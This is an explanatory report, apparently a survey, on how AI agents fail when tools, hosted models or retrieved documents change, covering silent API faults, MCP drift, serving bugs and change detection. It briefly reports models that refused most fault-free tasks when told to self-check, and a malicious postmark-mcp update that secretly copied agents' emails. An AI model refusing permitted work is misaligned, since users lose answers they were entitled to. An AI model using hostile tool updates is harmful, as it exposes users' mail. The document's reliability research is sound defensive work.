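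Dip and colleagues add two simpler checks. The first rejects any parameter name in the request that is not on the API's published list. The second repeats the query with a different filter value, because an unchanged count suggests that the API ignored the filter. It caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the real APIs had ignored.

### What agents do with a warning

To find out how an agent should use this evidence, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 artificial records with faults they could switch on. With a fault on, the catalogue would ignore a filter, for example, or treat "and" as "or". It returned only counts, and the fault affected every call, so repeating a call did not help. The seven open-weight models each attempted 36 counting tasks, twice under each of six faults and twice with no fault.

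| What the harness did when a count failed the check | Wrong answers under a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the model and permitted the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% | 84.9% |

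In SilentGuard, the method in the last row, the harness repeats a suspicious call once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the reply and then accepts only an answer that has passed the check.

The warning alone helped little, although the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default. Permission to abstain helped a great deal on average, but one model still answered wrongly 59% of the time. Permission without a check did almost nothing, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

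A further comparison tested the effects of showing a reviewer the evidence and of letting it block answers. Another language model judged each result. When the judge saw the results of the extra queries but could only advise the agent, 71.2% of answers were wrong. When it saw those results and the harness blocked every count it rejected, the figure fell to 6.1%. Blocking barely helped when the judge saw only the reply, which gave it no basis for a decision, and 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

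Three stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, also gave wrong counts in 89.4%, 62.3% and 59.0% of faulty runs when they had no guard. A warning cut Sol's rate to 11.3% but Terra's only to 53.9%, and Luna's rose slightly. SilentGuard kept all three at or below 1.4%. Telling the models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5% on average, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer. These runs took place on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech, whose policy bars the release of the logs, so outsiders cannot check the rates. The study did not include the newer GPT-6 models.

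### The cost of withholding answers

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. Under a fault, 95.8% of its responses were that the count could not be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The tradeoff in practice depends on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of tasks met a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of all tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67%, and 3.3% would be wrong.

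The 1.7% figure also covers only the kinds of fault they designed the check to catch. After finalizing the method, they wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. Wrong counts fell from 132 to 53, a much smaller improvement. All 53 came from faults that left the identity true. One of these faults made the catalogue match word stems instead of exact values, and the check never detected it. SilentGuard also withheld 43 correct counts because the API answered one of the extra queries wrongly.

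Automatic repair carries a different risk. In the same test, a version that tried to recover the right count another way returned 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user could not have told them apart from correct ones.

Retrying works better than SilentGuard for faults that clear quickly. On a benchmark by other researchers in which a fault affected only the first call to a tool, an agent that sent every call twice and kept the second reply completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But the agent that retried also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

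### When only the wording changes

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied three kinds of interface drift in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They added outdated examples and other new wording to tool descriptions, renamed or reordered parameters, and added tools with similar descriptions to the list.

Their remedy is a validator, a program that checks the model's call against the current schema. The call must name an available tool, fill in every required field and have the right structure. For example, an email tool's "recipient" field may be renamed "to" while the tool's description still contains an old example. A model that copies the example leaves "to" empty. The validator reports the missing field, and the model gets one chance to correct the call. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one.

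The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on two sets of tasks. The DICE-BENCH tasks are conversations among several people, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tasks are single requests. The tests changed the BFCL tasks more heavily, for example by adding three tools instead of one.

| | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 200 |
| Correct after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
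| Correct after a plain second attempt (separate run) | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Correct after validation and repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Tasks solved before the changes but failed after them | 22 | 45 |
| Of these, failures the validator detected | 20 | 45 |
| Of these, failures the repair fixed | 19 | 33 |

The validator detected 65 of the 67 failures that the changes caused. The other two were calls with a wrong value in a valid field. The validator would also have missed an agent that chose the wrong tool and filled in its fields properly, but none of the 67 failures were of this kind. The repair did not break any answers that had been correct.

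The scores after repair overstate how much damage the new wording did. In a separate run on the DICE-BENCH tasks, all the changes together lowered the model's score by five points, from 76.3% to 71.3%. The repair lifted the model above its starting score because it also fixed mistakes the model had been making before the changes. Lengthening the tool list hurt this model more than rewording it. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the changes one at a time, an extra tool lowered the score by 4.7 points, new descriptions by 1.3 and new parameter names by 0.7.

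Results varied across models. On the BFCL tasks, repair raised a larger Qwen model's score from 63.5% to 84.5%. Meta's Llama-4-Scout recovered from only one of 11 failures, largely because it often left out the tool's name. The older GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points before repair, which suggests that interface drift may be a smaller problem for stronger models. However, this is evidence from only one model.

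### Why the same change can be harmless or harmful

In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' study, a simple check of the request caught almost every failure. Changing a tool's wording leads to errors in the request, which a validator can find by comparing the request with the schema. The same check could not have caught the faults in Dip and colleagues' artificial catalogue, because the request was valid and the server returned the answer to a different query. Only further queries could reveal the error.

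A renamed filter can cause a visible error or a silent failure. If the API ignores unknown names and the harness does not check them, the agent receives an unfiltered count. If the harness has the API's current parameter list, it can reject the old name, and the agent can then look for the new one. In the test with misleading documentation for nine real APIs, this check alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, and the full SilentGuard did no better.

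Checking parameter names does not help when a value is wrong. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for iNaturalist that listed a valid parameter but the wrong date format, and the API ignores dates in that format. With only the name check, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20.0% by repeating the query with a different date, but nearly all the other answers were "cannot be determined", and only 2.9% were correct.

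Neither study followed a tool through an actual update. Dip and colleagues used mistaken requests and artificial faults. Chattopadhyay and colleagues invented the changes they tested, but compared them with 11 changelog entries from two companies, Notion and Stripe. Six entries directly matched the invented changes to descriptions or parameters, three resembled the extra tools, and two were larger redesigns of a kind the study had not tested. These 11 entries can show that such changes occur, but not how often.

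### How often real tools change

Tools on MCP servers appear to change or stop working very often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the version histories of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. They also checked a separate group of online servers weekly for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Those failures produced errors, so an agent's owner could at least see them.

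Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed all 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed "silently", which Kraishan defines as a change to the description or the server's address while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these servers had a new description, which could be as minor as a corrected typo. A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the survey cannot show how often a tool's behaviour changed.

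*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 MCP servers and found 1,197 changes to a tool's schema. In 580 of them, every old call remained valid, so an ordinary compatibility check would not have flagged them. But 412 of those 580 also allowed the tool to accept something new. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander let the agent choose which command interpreter to use, so a user who had approved the tool with rules written for one interpreter now had a tool that could use others. The paper also examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks users to approve a tool again after such a change, though it could not settle the question for two. The most sensitive changes came from a handful of servers, so the counts do not give a rate for MCP as a whole.

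*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) provides the best evidence that real updates change what a valid call does. A call to GitHub's MCP server that creates a code repository without a privacy setting makes the repository public in version 1.3.0 and private in version 1.4.0. The newer default is safer, but it creates a danger when both versions are running or when an operator goes back to the old one. A model given the new description may leave out the privacy setting because the new default is private. If the old version then handles the call, the code becomes public. Setting privacy explicitly avoided the problem in both versions.

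Kim and Kang also found that a tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same. Version 0.22.2 of the database tool DBHub altered data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool, they changed the tool's default recipient while calls were waiting for approval, and all 12 delayed calls ran with the new default. They chose their cases to demonstrate the problem, so the cases do not show how common it is.

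It is also unclear how much real updates harm agents overall. Liu and colleagues had a language model revise 123 servers over five rounds and used another model to score how well agents completed tasks, out of 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 7.15 to 6.77. They then tested 50 historical versions of real servers and report a similar loss, with GPT-5.4 scoring 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on historical ones. But here the agent did better with the newer tools, the opposite of the first test. The real updates may have improved the tools, or the tasks may have suited the current versions better.

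### Hostile updates

An update can also make a trusted tool harmful, as happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, the package worked normally up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. Postmark's *Security Alert* says that the company had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated it. The agent would not have noticed the change, because each email still reached its recipient. A validator would not have caught it either, because the agent's call was correct and the package added the blind copy. Koi warns that a tool can behave well for months before such an update, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*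 (2025) dates this package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but this is a guess that assumes a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15, or testing the update before accepting it, could have prevented the theft. The developer later deleted the package from npm, the public library that distributed it, but installed copies continued to work.

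## What happens when a hosted model, or the machines that run it, change?

The model that calls the tools is often a dependency too. A deployer requests a hosted model by name, such as Claude Sonnet 4. The name refers to a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Generating text from the weights also takes chips, software and settings, and the supplier can change any of these without changing the name.

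### What lies behind a model name

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different choice early in an answer can change everything after it.

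Tiny numerical differences can change which word a model picks. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.4003 and "no" has 0.4001. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and coarser rounding can make the two equal or reverse their order. Suppliers may round coarsely to save money, because quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits) makes a model cheaper to run. Yuan (2025) showed that the number of graphics chips, their version and the batch size (how many requests a machine processes together) can also change a model's answers and its accuracy, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the same request can get different answers at different times of day even if the supplier has changed nothing. Willison (2025), summarising work by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that this is true of every common type of chip.

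Changes to settings or instructions can also affect a model's output. Agno, a library that connects programs to models, used to ignore a temperature of 0 that a developer set for Claude. The API then applied its default, which is near 1.0, according to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026). Suppliers may also add a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the user does not see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

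A change in safety filters can affect which questions a model answers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version answered 21% of them directly and the June version answered 5%, probably because OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's serving systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

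| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) |
| What happened | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips favoured tokens that made no sense | New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the TPU compiler |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
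| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Fix began | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September |

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers increased the misrouting, which peaked two days later at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a conversation went to the wrong server, its later messages usually did too, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

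The corrupted output was sometimes easy to see, as when Thai characters appeared in an English answer. The bug in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, was harder to recognise. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token when the temperature was 0, and added a workaround. Some operations ran in a 16-bit number format and the compiler had moved others to 32 bits, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary.

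But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this search returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before the search or whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

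Only the compiler bug came from an outside component, and that component had not changed. Anthropic exposed the existing defect when it rewrote its own code. The routing error and the wrong setting were entirely Anthropic's own. For a hospital or bank that uses Claude, all three were changes at a supplier, in parts of the system it could not inspect. The effect also depended on where the customer bought access. Customers who bought the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud were not affected by the corrupted output or the compiler bug. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

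Anthropic repaired the fault by replacing the approximate search with an exact one, and warned that this further change might slightly alter which unlikely tokens the software considers. Customers who had tuned the setting that controls this might need to tune it again, much like the team in Sculley and colleagues' example whose model had learned to compensate for an error in a signal.

### Why detection took weeks

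Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the three faults on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began. In the report, Anthropic thanked users for the reports that helped isolate them.

Before releasing a change, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some answers, and tries the change on a small group of servers or users. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final score on a task barely changes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected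 them with that day's routine change.

Outside engineers disagreed about the remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Anthropic planned to rely mainly on better evaluations of whole answers. A unit test could have compared the approximate search with an exact one, but it might still have missed a bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes.

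A customer would have had even more trouble detecting the problem. If a customer had run a canary set (a fixed set of inputs with known outputs) of 50 prompts while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, and the prompts were routed independently, the chance that at least one was misrouted would have been 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%. Even then, its answer might have looked normal. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the chance was over 99.9%.

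### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the harness around the model and reports that the API and the machines running the models were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. An on-screen message explained the change. Most users kept the new default, but many found the answers less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, the company introduced a second change, meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an idle hour, to save the user money. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude kept working but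 lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

In the last change, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt on 16 April to make a wordy new model briefer. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Scores later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

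Developers who called the API from their own software avoided all of this, but those who had built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, did not, even though both used the same models. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug, partly because of two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public.

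### Could the complaints be chance?

People often complain that a model has got worse, but many of these complaints may not be caused by a problem at the supplier. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, people move on to harder tasks, and they are more likely to post about a run of bad answers than a run of good ones. In both incidents, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

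Small drops in a model's accuracy are hard to detect. If a model gets 80% of 100 test questions right, its score has a standard error of four points, so a repeat with new questions could easily come out at 76% or 84% even if the model hasn't changed. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 questions before the change and as many after it. A user is unlikely to notice a fall of that size from a few days of ordinary work. The same applies to the supplier's evaluations, so a small test that finds no drop is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

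But in both incidents, users were right that something was wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that some had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses before it confirmed the Claude Code faults. Users were less reliable about the cause. A common suspicion is that Anthropic lowers quality on purpose or because of demand, which the company denies ever doing. The Decoder argues that apparent declines in a model often come from changes in the tools or machines around it. That fits these cases, but the cases that become public are those in which a supplier found a fault, and nobody has counted the complaints for which no fault was found. Separating a real change from chance requires sending the same inputs repeatedly and comparing the answers statistically.

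### Early tests from outside

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the results depended heavily on what they counted. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. An application that ran the model's output directly would therefore have failed more often after the update, even though the code itself had improved.

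In the study's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly all of the 1,000 numbers composite, which scores about 50% without any calculation because half of them were prime. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning when prompted to. On a US medical exam, accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of the answers changed because the new version corrected some mistakes and made others. The two versions were openly separate releases, so the study measures how an update can affect an application and doesn't show that a supplier changed a model secretly.

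Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for undisclosed differences. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies host them. The researchers ran the weights themselves, sent the same prompts to 31 hosted versions, and compared the two sets of answers. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. Their statistic was

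D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both sets of answers come from the same model, D should be close to zero. The test flagged 11 of the 31, using about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts and costing under $1 per audit. At the time, only two of the nine hosting companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers.

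A flagged service was not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test rarely detected quantization in a smaller model, and that different serving software could produce a large distance between two copies of the same model. A large distance is therefore poor evidence that a host has cheated. This matters less to a deployer, whose results can also change with the serving software. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and report that they did not share the work with the company before publication.

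### Tracking a model with one letter

Repeating such an audit every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper signal in log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible token. Some APIs return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The test, called logprob tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Do this ten times.
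2. Repeat the ten requests later.
3. Average the log probability of each token in each group. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Calculate S, the average absolute difference between the two groups' averages.
5. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten many times, recalculating S each time. If the shuffled values rarely reach the real one, the model has probably changed.

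Suppose the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 in the first group and −0.70, −1.00 and −2.90 in the second. Then S = (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.23. Whether this is large depends on how much the values normally fluctuate, which the shuffling measures.

| Method | Accuracy at detecting changes (AUC) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
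| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues measured accuracy on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the gain in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a full test of 20 requests takes most of a day.

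They then monitored 189 hosted models from ten companies for over four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per model every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 models. The researchers asked some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Most of the changes are therefore unconfirmed, and at least one was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

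The method has limits. Only 23% of the models reachable through OpenRouter return log probabilities. A supplier can also block requests for very short outputs, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A change that only shortens answers may not affect the first token. An intermittent fault like Anthropic's misrouting, which affected 0.8% of requests, would barely change an average of ten replies.

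### Tests that need only the answers

If an API hides the probabilities, a tester can look for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs. At temperature 0 a model should give the same first token every time, but on these prompts small numerical fluctuations make it alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. To find border inputs, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers. They found some for 78% of the 131 hosted models they tested.

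A single border input gives too many false alarms, because three samples from an even tie will all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³) even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per model per year.

Daily monitoring of 53 hosted models over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a larger model, Ministral-3-14B.

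### Does pinning solve the problem?

Deployers pin a dated or versioned model name to keep using the same model, and this often works. For example, logprob tracking found no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. But the supplier's router uses the name to select a model, and suppliers sometimes redirect the name to a different one.

In May 2025, Google redirected the name of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview dated 25 March to a version dated 6 May. It announced the change in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and said developers needed to take no action. A developer who had missed the announcement wrote in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that they were receiving truncated, unusable answers and had spent hours looking for the error in their own code. The redirect may not have caused the truncation, but the "modelVersion" field in the model's response named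 the May version, so a program that compared it with the requested name would have detected the switch at once. Google later redirected the May name as well, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

These were previews, for which hosts promise less. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, for example, permits silent updates to experimental and preview models but rules them out once a model is generally available. Other hosts redirect requests for ordinary models to different ones. Together AI does not redirect automatically when a new model's behaviour differs greatly, yet its list of active redirects includes the switch from the Mistral model to Ministral, which it describes as the same lineage. In *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026), Cloudflare told customers that from 30 May it would send requests for Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6 at a higher price, so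 a customer who missed the notice might learn of the change from the bill.

Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the model. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists 19 February 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its replacement. It retired Llama 3.1 8B in April, and the replacement is a DeepSeek model from a different company. Customers have to change the model name in their programs. At Baseten, another host, requests that use the old name of a withdrawn Qwen model return an error, according to its *Model API Deprecation (Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507)*.

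Even a model name that always refers to the same version fixes only the weights. The 2025 faults in Anthropic's service were in routing, server settings and compiled code, so requesting an exact version of Sonnet 4 would not have prevented them. The Claude Code faults also occurred without any change to the models, and avoiding them would have required controlling the harness's version and settings as well.

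A deployer can get closer to a fixed system by running an open-weight model on machines reserved for its own use. Baseten offered this to customers who wanted to keep the withdrawn Qwen model. The deployer or its contracted host then decides when to replace the chips or serving software, but Yuan's results suggest that the model should be retested after each replacement.

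## What happens when the documents or data an AI reads change?

A deployer can keep its model unchanged and still get different answers, because many AI systems look up documents, often ones that belong to someone else, before they answer. Developers use this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to give a model facts that are newer than its training data or private to the deployer.

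### How retrieval works

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers doctors' questions from published treatment guidelines.

1. A program copies the guidelines and cuts them into short passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores the passages and vectors in an index.
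3. A doctor asks how many days to give an antibiotic. The embedding model converts the question into a vector, and the search finds the passages with the closest vectors.
4. Some systems then use another model, a re-ranker, to put the results in a better order.
5. The system places the top few passages before the language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

Some systems match words instead of vectors. Others send the question to a web search service, whose supplier controls every step except the last.

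Suppose the guideline's authors shorten the treatment from ten days to five. If the hospital has not copied the new edition, its index is stale and the assistant still answers "ten days". If it added the new edition without deleting the old one, the search may find both. If the authors withdraw the guideline, the copy in the index remains. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes the same problem for human readers, who can miss a retraction because they consult an archived copy of the paper. A new embedding model or re-ranker could also move the right passage from third place to thirtieth, too low to be passed to the language model. And if a publisher blocks the copying program, the search returns passages from other sources instead.

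These changes rarely cause an error. The search returns the closest passages it has, even if they match poorly, and the language model writes as fluently from an old passage as from a new one. The answer can also cite its source accurately, since the old guideline does recommend ten days.

With a stale index, nothing in the hospital's own system has changed. Pinning the guidelines would make this failure certain.

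### Answers from outdated documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document turns a right answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts for four decades to defer to federal agencies. They asked a model about each case without any documents, kept the questions it answered correctly, and asked those again with a short statement of the old position.

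One such statement made a Llama model wrong on 30% of these questions and a Qwen model wrong on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The samples were small, at 53 and 51 questions, but the instruction made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none. In a wider test of four open-weight models with the instruction, the rate ranged from 17% on some software questions to 91% in medicine. GPT-5.5, a newer model, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

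Developers have good reason to tell a model to trust the documents, because the model's own knowledge also goes out of date. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 76% of questions about recent medical reversals correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% correctly. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied an up-to-date document, the open-weight models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. The instruction therefore helps until the index becomes stale, after which it does harm.

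Models rejected outdated advice more reliably when told when it had stopped applying. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, so that the advice was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. Changing this date alone made little difference. But when the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. A guideline can't be published with its end date already on it, so someone working on the deployed system has to learn of the replacement when it appears and add the date to the index.

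Ahmed and colleagues usually showed the model a single document, which is a harsh test because a real search may also find the new version. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this easier case in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, found facts that had changed, and built 96,124 questions from them. In tests on 10,000 of these, they told the models the current date and the date of each passage, and asked them to prefer the latest information. The table compares two sets of three passages, each including one passage with the current answer. In one set, the other two passages are related but do not answer the question. In the other set, an outdated passage replaces one of those two.

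| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no outdated passage | 93.0% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Correct, one outdated passage | 81.1% | 66.9% | 54.5% |
| Wrong or misleading, no outdated passage | 4.3% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Wrong or misleading, one outdated passage | 14.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model said it did not know. An outdated guideline can be worse than a missing one, because the models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, and were more likely to express uncertainty when it found neither current nor outdated ones.

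The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and different models did better with different orders. Llama 70B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with the newest passage first and 73.5% with the oldest first. Qwen 7B answered 41.4% correctly with the newest first and 63.9% with the oldest first. A search supplier that changed its sort order could therefore improve answers for a customer using one model and worsen them for a customer using another.

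Better searching does not easily remove old passages, because they closely resemble the new ones. Ouyang and colleagues found an outdated document among the top five results for 88% of questions, and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent documents cut the first figure to 50%, but it also cut the second to 70%. The test may exaggerate the problem, since each outdated document was an earlier version of the same Wikipedia article. Ahmed and colleagues got a smaller improvement from a re-ranker that considered dates, which made outdated documents mislead the model 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points less often. Missing dates removed most of that gain, and wrong dates could make the re-ranker favour the old documents.

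### When a changed collection does little harm

A collection of documents can also change a great deal and still contain the answers users need. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, and nine related projects in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own documentation had shrunk by 67%, but the ten projects together still contained every fact needed to answer 202 of 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain. Much of the material now appeared elsewhere, such as in the documentation of LlamaIndex, a competitor.

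This result depends on the breadth of the collection. LangChain's share of the useful passages fell from 51% to 25%, so a system that indexed only LangChain would have had much less useful material. The researchers also rebuilt the index for 2025, which a neglectful deployer would not have done. They took the required facts from answers written when the questions were first asked, so the study shows that the collection still supported the old answers, some of which may no longer suit the current software. A language model judged which passages supported which facts.

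Search quality changed more for some methods than for others. A measure of how many needed facts the top 20 results covered fell from 0.58 to 0.49 for BM25, the standard word-matching method, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for Qwen3 8B, one of the two best-scoring embedding models in the test. Kuissi and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of finished answers.

### A different search through the same documents

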